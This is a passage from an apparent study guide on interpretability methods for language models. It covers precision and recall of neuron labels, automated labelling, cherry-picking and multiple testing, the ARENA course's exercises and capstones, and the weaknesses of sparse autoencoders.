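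### Precision and recall

Suppose a feature occurs on 1,000 of a million tokens of ordinary text. A neuron fires on 5,000 of the million tokens, including 800 of those where the feature occurs.

| | Feature present | Feature absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 800 | 4,200 | 5,000 |
| Neuron silent | 200 | 994,800 | 995,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a feature occurs 1,000 times in a dataset, and a neuron fires 5,000 times, 800 of them on the feature. The neuron's recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which it fires, is 800 / 1,000 = 80%. Its precision, the share of its firings that are on the feature, is 800 / 5,000 = 16%. The 20 strongest firings could still all be on the feature, since they make up only 0.4% of the total. A student who reads only those 20 will think the neuron is nearly perfect, even though 84% of its firings are on something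 else.

A more careful student might test 50 tokens that have the feature and 50 random tokens that don't. The neuron should fire on about 40 of the first group. It fires on only 4,200 of the 999,000 tokens without the feature, or 0.42%, so it should fire about 0.2 times in the second group. Precision in this test is then 40 / 40.2, or more than 99%. It is higher than in the full text because tokens with the feature make up half of the test but only a thousandth of the text.

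Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of research papers, with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the best). Raw counts showed that paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section titles. The label needed only a small correction, but the need for it wasn't apparent from the F1 score.

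The easiest remedy is to read a random sample of the neuron's firings instead of the strongest ones. In the example above, the chance that five random firings all show the feature is 0.16⁵, about 1 in 10,000. Sampling separately from weak, medium and strong activations is better still, because it may show that the label holds above some level. If the neuron's activation exceeds 3 on 400 tokens and 380 of them show the feature, then "activations above 3 indicate the feature" has a precision of 95% and a recall of 38%. This is a respectable finding if the student reports both numbers.

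Precision and recall also show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a neuron tested on two pictures of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires only on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". The label "animal" has 100% precision, because everything that makes the neuron fire is an animal, but only 50% recall, because the neuron fires on three of the six animals. The label "dog" has 100% recall but 67% precision, because the cat also makes the neuron fire. Someone who checks only whether the top examples fit the label will accept "animal" as readily as "pet".

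To catch a label that is too broad, the student therefore needs to test inputs that the label covers but on which they suspect the neuron won't fire, such as the bear. Catching a label that is too narrow requires a random sample of the inputs on which the neuron fires, which will include the cat. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels by making correct labels deliberately too narrow or too broad, and only five reliably gave the altered labels lower scores. Readers should check how each paper defines "precision" and "recall", because some papers, including theirs, treat the label as a prediction about the neuron and so swap the two names.

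### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

One of the methods that failed those checks scored a label on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. OpenAI had used it in 2023 to score GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly, with the activation at each token. GPT-4 wrote a short label for the neuron. In a separate step, GPT-4 received the label and some text without the activations, and predicted the activation at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

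The team also ran a more demanding test, putting the predicted activations into GPT-2 XL while it ran and measuring how much its output changed. This took too much compute to use widely, so they relied on the correlation. Most labels scored poorly, with an average of 0.147 in layer 10. The high-scoring ones reached at least 0.8, and OpenAI said that these accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour "according to GPT‑4". OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring label could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

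Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the labels that scored at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6%. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. The neurons fired on 64% of these. The researchers also searched a large body of text for whatever made each neuron fire, and even for these labels, only 50% of it fitted. The average F1 was 0.56, against zero for labels paired with neurons at random, so the labels did carry real information. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in a test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

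OpenAI's score missed these failures because it used only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might fire on "2000" but be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If 1 passage in 1,000 does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the bad label will almost always get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, F1 and the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1. This is partly because the labels were selected to score between 0.8 and 1, which left little room for them to differ, but a student choosing among them would still gain nothing from picking the highest.

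Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons. They chose tasks that GPT-2 XL performs correctly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They then replaced some neurons' activations with those from a run on another year and checked whether the answer changed to match. Neurons picked by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as neurons picked at random, except on tasks involving numbers. Neurons picked because their activations closely tracked the relevant words did far better. The labels are therefore a poor guide for editing a model, although a neuron with little effect of its own may still have a correct label.

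Vague wording also makes some labels hard to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes lasagne, so it is hard to tell whether a neuron that responds to lasagne fits the label. Before testing such a label, a student has to replace it with one that makes clear what is included.

### Automated labels in 2025 and 2026

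Labelling has become much cheaper since then. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI, cuts the cost about 150-fold. Delphi asks a model only whether a neuron or latent will fire somewhere in a passage, which is easier than predicting a number for every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 to label and score 540 latents with this method. Scoring accounted for $45 and used 100 passages for each latent, 50 spread over the whole range of activations and 50 on which the latent did not fire.

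The choice of passages has improved too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model that writes a label is given up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A different company's model then tests the label on articles that weren't shown to the first model. Some of the passages on which the latent doesn't fire are deliberately difficult, because another latent with a similar direction does fire on them. A student could copy this procedure for one neuron in a day or two.

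Random silent passages still tell you little about recall. In the million-token example, the neuron misses the feature on 200 of 995,000 silent tokens, so a random sample of 50 would almost never include a miss. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain these failures. Human judges who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

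Agents can now also run the cycle of guessing and testing that a student would do by hand. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes a label, writes 12 passages on which the latent should fire and 12 matched ones on which it shouldn't, runs them, and revises the label, up to four times. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando then ranked all the labels on seven measures. A revised label came first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

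Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. With four revised labels and one original, a revised label would come first 80% of the time if the ranking were random. The individual cases are more persuasive. For one latent, the original label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that informal French mattered instead. For another, the agent could not settle on a label and marked the latent as polysemantic, which is often correct and which a single-pass labeller rarely does.

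### Picking one neuron out of 500

A student who browses neurons has far more than four chances to find a pattern by luck. Suppose a neuron with no clear meaning shows a convincing pattern in its top examples 1% of the time. Among 500 such neurons, the student should expect five false finds, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If the write-up presents only the most striking neuron, readers can't tell it from a real discovery. The actual rate is probably higher than 1%. In the BERT study, even random sets of sentences produced an agreed pattern 14% of the time, which would give 70 false finds among 500 neurons.

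Reporting the 500 is the easiest remedy and takes only one sentence. Testing the five patterns on fresh text is the most effective. If they arose by luck alone, each again has a 1% chance of passing, so on average only 0.05 of them would pass. Another option is to choose at random. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the republished version of a 2024 Anthropic study, compares 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons, so its conclusion doesn't rest on the best-looking ones.

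A control on random directions takes about an hour. The student collects the top examples for 20 candidate neurons and for 20 random directions in the same layer, shuffles the 40 sets, and asks a friend to name any pattern in each. If the friend finds as many patterns for the random directions as for the neurons, the patterns aren't evidence of what the neurons represent.

Statisticians have begun to take an interest in these problems. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists cherry-picking among the problems in interpretability research and calls for ways to correct for multiple tests when researchers screen thousands of neurons. Neuroscientists had to learn to make the same correction. In 2009 a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that apparently responded, because the standard analysis tested many regions without correcting for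 the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the experiment with a BERT whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could partly predict this from the activations. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations. The probe's success is harder to rule out, because a random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and a word like "terrible" suggests a negative review. For the same reason, shuffling the review labels would not expose the problem, and feature labels for sparse autoencoders can score well even on untrained models. The paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on a copy of the model with random weights and attributing only the difference in results to training.

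### Results that depend on the analyst's choices

Researchers also select without meaning to when they choose a dataset, a cut-off or a way of averaging. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices matter in the search for circuits, the sets of components that produce a behaviour. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings from published code on one well-known task in GPT-2 Small, choosing the right name to end a sentence. Fewer than half produced a circuit. Of those that did, two combinations picked at random gave different answers 73.2% of the time about which layers produced the behaviour and how many components were involved. The most common answer was the early layers, and the second most common was the late layers.

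Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at their layers, the figure fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits. So the method finds something, though less than a single published diagram would suggest. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found large changes in circuits across three tasks and three models. In one test, they changed only the prompts, redrawing them at random from the same dataset 100 times. They want researchers to report this kind of variation routinely.

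Testing one neuron involves fewer choices than testing a circuit, but the same habit applies. A student who picked a cut-off of 2 can also report the results for 1 and 3. If the neuron fires on 45 of 50 new passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the student can fairly report "about 90%" but can't claim that the neuron is more reliable than one that fired on 42. Mahale also wrote two abstracts before running the main experiment, one for each possible outcome. A student who can't write both probably has a claim that no result could refute.

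### Errors in setting up the test

Some false claims come from mistakes that no amount of sampling will fix. A common one is to explain an activation by words that come later, which a model like GPT-2 had not yet read. The mistake is easy to make because top examples usually appear as whole sentences with one token highlighted. The remedy is to cut the passage off right after the highlighted token and run it again. The activation should stay the same, and whatever explains it must be in the text that remains. (BERT is an exception, since it reads in both directions.)

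Tokenization causes false misses. Gurnee and colleagues note that "Harvard" splits into two tokens when no space comes before it. A student who tests a neuron for universities on a list with one name per line may therefore read the activation at "Har" and record a miss. Huang and colleagues take the highest activation across a word's tokens, which is a sensible default as long as the non-examples get the same treatment.

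Steering makes it especially tempting to pick out striking examples, because every run produces text to read. Suppose a student adds a supposed "wedding" direction, and GPT-2 continues "The weather today" with a paragraph about a bride. If weddings turn up in 1% of ordinary continuations and the student has generated 200, about two should mention a wedding even if the direction has no effect. The controls from the happiness exercise, random directions and a rater who doesn't know which text is which, work here too, provided the student fixes the prompts and the strength in advance. If the wedding direction produced 20 mentions of weddings in 50 continuations, and each random direction produced only one or two in 50, that would be a real effect, and the student could use the bride paragraph to illustrate it in the write-up.

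### Whether single cases are worth studying

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that cherry-picking was a problem across the field, not just among beginners. Casper mainly criticized influential early papers on image models, which based their arguments on a series of handpicked examples and did not correct for the number of candidates they were chosen from. The pictures in those papers were much clearer than the same methods typically produce. One paper presented a neuron that seemed to respond to cats, foxes and the fronts of cars. Casper called this a great hypothesis but thought the evidence didn't show that it fully explained the neuron. Casper also worried that if people judge methods by their best results, the field will develop methods that do well only in the best case.

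Chris Olah, lead author on those papers, defends this style of work with Jermyn in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. The discovery of cells, for example, was a qualitative result, and it took many decades to lead to anything like counting white blood cells in cancer research. On this view, researchers learn what there is to count by studying single cases closely, and this can supply the hypothesis that a strict statistical test needs.

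Casper also wanted exploratory work to continue, only with a smaller share of the effort, so the two positions are closer than they look. Olah and Jermyn are right about where to start a first project, because a beginner limited to random samples and pre-planned tests will have little to test. But the comparison with cells leaves out replication. Anyone with a microscope could see cells again in another piece of tissue, whereas the song questions of neuron 221 disappeared when the researchers looked at a second dataset. A student can check a second dataset in an afternoon, and should do so before putting the label in a title.

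## From course exercise to own project in ARENA

It is easier to learn how to test a claim on a problem that somebody has already solved. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London course built largely from such problems, and it publishes its exercises for free. The exercises influence which projects people choose afterwards, because students who finish one have working code, a model and a method.

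The in-person course lasts four or five weeks. ARENA scheduled its ninth round for 5 October to 6 November 2026. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spend one week on transformers and interpretability, one on reinforcement learning, one on evaluating models and the last on a capstone project. The course covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend. It is hard to get into. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth round, which 26 people finished. The organisers say the course is not a true entry-level programme.

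Most people will therefore use the online material. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) listed five chapters in August 2026. The interpretability chapter is the largest, with 12 exercise sets. Two cover building a transformer from scratch and taking a first look inside one. Four are about reading or changing activations, with linear probes, steering, sparse autoencoders, and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Two are about circuits. The last four use small models whose task is fully known, such as checking whether brackets balance or predicting legal moves in the board game Othello.

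The exercises run in Colab, so a student can start without installing anything. Exercise numbers in older guides can be out of date. The superposition set was 1.3.1 in 2024 and is now 1.5.4, so finding exercises by title is safer.

### How an exercise gets made

Callum McDougall, who founded the course, wrote many of the interpretability exercises by replicating papers. He picks an active research topic that needs little compute, preferably one with published code. He then reproduces the main results in a notebook, often in one intense weekend, and writes explanations to himself whenever something confuses him. Finally, he splits the notebook into steps. In each step, the student writes one function that depends on one idea, with hints for the places where McDougall got stuck.

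For the superposition exercises, he started from a notebook that Anthropic released with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. At first he just deleted a few lines for students to fill in. Later he noticed that the code for a useful quantity, the share of a dimension that each feature gets, was hidden inside a plotting function, so he made it a separate exercise.

McDougall also wants each section to end with a satisfying plot or some model output, and he left out one influential method partly because it required careful execution of an exact procedure and contained few new ideas. These choices make sense for teaching, but much of research is careful execution. Students also never see the papers he decided against or the parts of a replication that produced nothing useful.

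### Recovering five known features

The toy-model exercise is a smaller version of Elhage and colleagues' experiment. The student builds a network that compresses the strengths of five artificial features, *x*, into two numbers, *h* = *W x*, and trains it to reconstruct the strengths with the same formula as the original, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). Since *W* has one column of two numbers for each feature, the student can draw the columns as five arrows on a page.

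When the features are rare enough for superposition, all five arrows appear, in a regular pentagon. A little trigonometry shows why this works. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart. If the arrows have length one and only the first feature is present, at full strength, reading back along the arrows gives 1 for that feature, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for its two neighbours, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative values. A constant *b* of −0.31 would remove the neighbours' share too, but it would cut the correct answer to 0.69. Making the arrows about 1.2 long and setting *b* to −0.45 solves this:

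1.45 − 0.45 = 1 for the feature that is present

0.45 − 0.45 = 0 for its neighbours

At half strength, though, the same settings return 0.28 instead of 0.5, so the trained network has to compromise.

The student then trains a sparse autoencoder on the pairs of numbers *h* alone, as if *W* were unknown. The autoencoder has five latents, and its loss includes a penalty on their total activation. Some latents usually stop firing early on, and the student restarts them in new directions, which is called resampling. In McDougall's *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, every autoencoder in the demonstration ends up representing all five features. The student can confirm this by checking that each latent lines up with one arrow.

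Knowing the arrows also makes it easier to spot a failure that would otherwise be hard to see. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can rebuild any point on the page with zero error, but at most one of them can line up with an arrow of the pentagon. An autoencoder can settle on such a solution if its penalty is too weak. Kaieda, who was working through this exercise in August 2026, planned an article about how a reconstruction loss of 0.0000 does not mean the latents are readable.

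### Taking away the answers

A real language model has no known feature directions to compare the latents against. arena-in-12-weeks' *SAEs on real models*, an anonymous study guide to the course, presents this as the main difference between its week on toy models and the next week. An autoencoder trained on a real model learns a set of latents, and people have to test whether each one corresponds to a feature.

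As an intermediate step, it helps for the student to ask a new question about the toy model. There is no longer a solution to copy, but the student can still check the answer. Suppose the student changes the data so that two of the features nearly always occur together. If their arrows have length one and are at right angles, two separate latents need a total activation of 2 to represent both at full strength, while one latent pointing between them needs only √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore learn the combination and miss the two features. The student can predict how often the features must occur together before this happens, then train a few autoencoders and check the results against *W*. Each run is quick on an ordinary laptop.

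Kaieda reached new questions in a similar way, by working through the exercises with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and running an extra experiment whenever an answer seemed incomplete. One of these experiments led to a planned article on two tools that gave opposite results when measuring whether an attention head matters. An agent can also fill in every function, but then the student learns very little.

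### What capstones build on

The course encourages participants to spend the capstone week replicating a paper related to the exercises and, if possible, extending it. For example, ARENA suggests taking the method from the exercise on how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name to end a sentence and applying it to another circuit. This is good advice for a one-week project. Someone who starts from code that reproduces a known result can tell a bug from a negative finding, because working code should still reproduce the old result. The drawback is that participants tend to choose the method before the question. O'Rourke and McDougall, reporting on the 2023 round, thought interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because it had so much teaching material.

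One of the 2023 capstones judged most impressive looked for "truth directions" in GPT-2 XL. By 2026 this was close to a standard exercise. *New ARENA material* (McDougall, 2026) announced a set of exercises on linear probes in which students replicate a paper on how models represent true and false statements. A participant who chose the same project today would need to add something to it.

In 2024 two participants spent four days on MELBO, a method that looks for steering directions without labelled examples. It adds a vector of fixed length about a quarter of the way through the model and trains it to change the activations three quarters of the way through as much as possible. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* describes how the pair trained 128 such vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a single prompt. Some made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese. Two others made it respond like a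 mental health helpline, so that it answered a question about the nearest airport with the number of a crisis line. The pair reported that they did not find a counterpart to the original study's Minecraft vector.

Some of these vectors probably correspond to something the model represents, since a random vector would be unlikely to make it write Vietnamese. This doesn't show whether the model uses the same directions when it reads ordinary text. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who had mentored earlier capstones, called the project a good outcome for a week's work. He suggested starting on that question by looking at each vector's top-activating examples, ranked by the vector's dot product with the model's activations.

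The write-up also contains an error that a test on a case with a known answer would have caught. The vectors had to be long enough to change the output but short enough to avoid nonsense, and the pair chose the length partly with a "diversity score", which peaked at a length of about 0.7. They define the score as the average cosine similarity between the model's answers under different vectors, but that average is higher when the answers are more alike. Very short vectors barely change the answers, so the score should be close to 1 there, yet it was low. The description probably doesn't match the code. Computing the score once with vectors of length zero, when all the answers are identical, would have shown whether it measured similarity or diversity.

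*Run-time Steering Can Surpass Post-Training* (2025), a capstone from another course, the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp, makes a much bolder claim. It subtracts a model's average activations on memory questions from those on reasoning questions, much as in the happiness exercise, and adds the difference back while the model runs. With the difference added at layer 6, the basic version of Llama-3.2-1B beat the version trained to follow instructions on a set of hard multiple-choice questions. It almost matched a model trained to reason, at about 23%.

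The post states that random vectors weren't tried, though that control would use the same code and take perhaps an hour. Without it, the gain may have nothing to do with reasoning. Adding the vector might, for example, make a basic model more likely to reply with one of the answer letters. Layer 6 was also the best of the layers tried, and choosing it by its score on the test questions would favour lucky results. The experiment was reasonable for a week's work, but it didn't support the post's title.

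### What participants report

ARENA surveys its participants before the first day and again on the last. The two rounds in the first half of 2026 produced these averages:

| | January–February | May–June |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 29 | 26 |
| Skill in interpretability, out of 10 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Confidence in finding circuits, out of 10 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Estimated weeks to learn the interpretability material alone | 3.2 | 2.4 |

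All of these are participants' own estimates, unchecked by any test of skill. A rise in confidence also doesn't mean that participants covered the whole chapter. In the later round, some reported that they and others had got through only about half of the interpretability week's material. O'Rourke and McDougall had wanted to judge capstones on depth of understanding, originality, clarity and engineering practice. That would give better evidence of readiness for research, but ARENA's 2026 reports still rely mostly on the surveys. The closest evidence on independent work comes from the 2023 round, in which 12 of 15 respondents agreed that the capstone had given them a clearer idea of independent research and prepared them better for it.

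The job figures are weak evidence of the course's effect. Six participants finished the May–June round with full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. In the fifth round, ARENA counted eight people with offers, most of which also predated the course. TARA, a part-time course in the Asia-Pacific region that teaches ARENA's curriculum, tracked 15 of its 2025 graduates, nine of whom won a fellowship or a safety job within a year. Some of them would probably have done so anyway, since TARA, like ARENA, selects its students. Comparing graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative, although it would still include the benefit of having the course on a CV.

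### How much of it to do

Neel Nanda advises newcomers to do only selected sections of ARENA and then move on to small projects of their own. The main argument is that exercises leave out the hardest decisions. A failed test in an exercise means the student's code is wrong, but a failed experiment in research may also mean that the idea is wrong or that the feature doesn't exist. Students get better at telling these causes apart only by working on questions that don't come with a solutions notebook.

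The curriculum can also fall behind current research. ARENA acknowledges that leading techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months. It completed its largest expansion early in 2026, but three of the 12 interpretability sets still cover sparse autoencoders, which Nanda had become less excited about a year earlier. One participant in the May–June round asked whether the course should give less weight to interpretability as a whole.

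There is still a good case for doing more than the minimum. Someone who has practised only with linear probes will tend to use them for every question, while a student who has spent a day each on probes, steering and patching can choose between them. Basic mistakes are also easier to fix in exercises. Kaieda got stuck mostly on the shapes of arrays, not on the mathematics, and such bugs are much easier to find when the correct output is available. For some people the structure matters more than the content. One participant in the May–June round said the main benefit was the motivation to do the work at all, and a self-taught student who abandons the exercises for an open question may lose that.

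A reasonable plan is to do the two basic sets, then the one closest to the intended project, and to come back for another when the project needs it. This works because McDougall wrote the new sets so that students can start with any of them. The newest sets take one or two days each. If the older ones take as long, three sets would take about a week of full-time work at most, and all 12 would take two and a half to five weeks.

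## A first project built on sparse autoencoders

In ARENA's toy exercise, a sparse autoencoder recovers five features that the student already knows. From late 2023, many newcomers applied the method to real language models, where it seemed to list a model's features without anyone having to guess them. For about two years it was the obvious first project. Much of the evidence since then has counted against the method, but it still has uses, and a beginner can build a good project on it.

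### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a residual stream vector *r* into a much longer list of numbers, *z*. The decoder uses *z* to build an approximation of the original vector, *r*′:

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *r* + *b*_enc)

*r*′ = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Each entry of *z* is the activation of one latent. A latent fires when *r* points far enough along its row of *W*_enc, and it then adds a multiple of its column of *W*_dec to the reconstruction. A neuron in an MLP block does much the same with *w*_in and *w*_out. What differs is the training. The researcher saves a model's activations at one layer over a large body of text, then adjusts the SAE to minimise

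loss = |*r* − *r*′|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents at zero on any one token. The number λ sets the balance between them. The columns of *W*_dec are usually fixed at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking *z* and lengthening the columns to compensate.

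The penalty discourages perfect but meaningless reconstructions, like the four-latent one in the toy exercise. It relies on the idea that any one passage involves only a few of a model's many features. If so, the accurate description of *r* with the lowest penalty might use one latent for each feature present.

The penalty also shrinks the activations. Suppose a feature has strength *a*, and its latent has exactly the right direction and fires alone with activation *z*. The loss is then (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = *a* − λ/2. The activation is therefore too low by λ/2, or zero if the feature is weaker than λ/2. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage: TopK SAEs keep the *K* largest activations and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a threshold and leave activations above it unchanged.

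In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of a typical size on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The model's residual stream has 2,304 numbers, and each SAE had 73,728 latents, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Training each SAE on 500 million tokens of text took about 12 hours on a data-centre graphics card.

### Why beginners took it up

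Most beginners never had to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope did the same for Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia displayed their latents with labels and top-activating examples, so a student could find a candidate feature within minutes. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) shows that such work needs little text. It trains no SAEs and studies 300 existing latents in each of four models, using 2,048 passages of 48 tokens per model. Each model's passages total about 98,000 tokens, a five-thousandth of what Korznikov and colleagues used to train one SAE.

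The early results were also exciting because the latents were clearer than single neurons had usually been. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to a model with 70 million parameters and used automated labels to score how interpretable the latents were, including on randomly chosen text. In the same year, Anthropic researchers found latents for features such as Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. In 2024 they amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in a version of Claude, and the chatbot mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer.

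### Splitting and absorption

A latent with a clear label may still match the feature poorly. One reason is splitting, in which a larger SAE has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a small "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the student notices it, but a student who finds only one of the two latents might conclude that it misses half its cases, without realizing that the other latent covers them.

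Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps that are hard to predict. It is a one-sided version of the problem with toy features that nearly always occur together. Let *a* and *b* be perpendicular unit vectors, with *a* the direction for "starts with S" and *b* the direction for the word "short". The model stores *a* on " sun" and *a* + *b* on " short".

As with those toy features, a single latent pointing along *a* + *b* represents " short" at a lower penalty than two separate latents. If the "short" latent takes that direction, the "starts with S" latent must not activate on " short". Its encoder can achieve this by pointing along *a* − *b*, which gives 1 on " sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on " short". Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on " short", even though the word starts with S.

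Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They then found it in Gemma 2 2B. One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on " short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent pointed only about a fifth as far along the "starts with S" direction as the first latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

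The first-letter tests from 2024 found absorption in every SAE examined, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in the larger and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because the tests count only cases where one absorbing latent clearly dominates. Some newer designs seem to reduce the problem. *Tree SAE* (2026), a design for features that form a hierarchy, still relies on those tests to measure absorption.

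A latent's misses are concentrated on certain words. A "medicine" latent might fire on hundreds of drug names but never on "aspirin". A student can best check for this by collecting the misses and seeing which other latents fire on them.

### High scores from random networks

Automated labels made SAEs look better than they were. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. A language model labelled 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the label to judge whether the latent had fired on those tokens.

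In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. A control used the trained model but replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Its scores were close to chance, which shows that the test could produce low scores, but it didn't do so for random networks.

The likely reason is the same as for the random BERT, which still passed on some information about its input words. One latent in an untrained model fired on the word "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, student essays or a vehicle's documents. The label "the word 'papers'" is accurate and would score highly, but it describes the input more than anything the model has computed. In the trained models, but not the random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average label score can't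 show whether SAEs find more in a trained model, not that they find nothing more. A student can do a rough version of their check by counting the different tokens a latent fires on in its top examples. If there is only one, a search for that word would probably work as well as the latent.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE and left the language model alone. They fixed some of the SAE's weights at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest:

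| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs could still learn a lot, so this result is less damning than it looks. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In another version, the decoder was entirely random, but the encoder could still learn when each latent should fire.

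Their synthetic test is harder to dismiss because the correct directions were known. They built activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs reconstructed 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% of the directions. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's features, especially the rare ones.

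### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAE latents matched a model's features, they should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they compared five standard methods of training a classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations and picked the one that did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with classifiers trained on SAE latents as additional options. Adding these options made the final results slightly worse on average.

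Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and found that SAEs gave no meaningful average benefit at any size. They found the same with unbalanced classes and with wrong labels. SAEs had seemed most likely to help when labels were scarce, since a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers.

A latent's label can be misleadingly broad. One latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. (AUC is the chance that a random example with the feature scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire at all on the French for "living room". A more accurate label would have been "the English phrase 'living room'".

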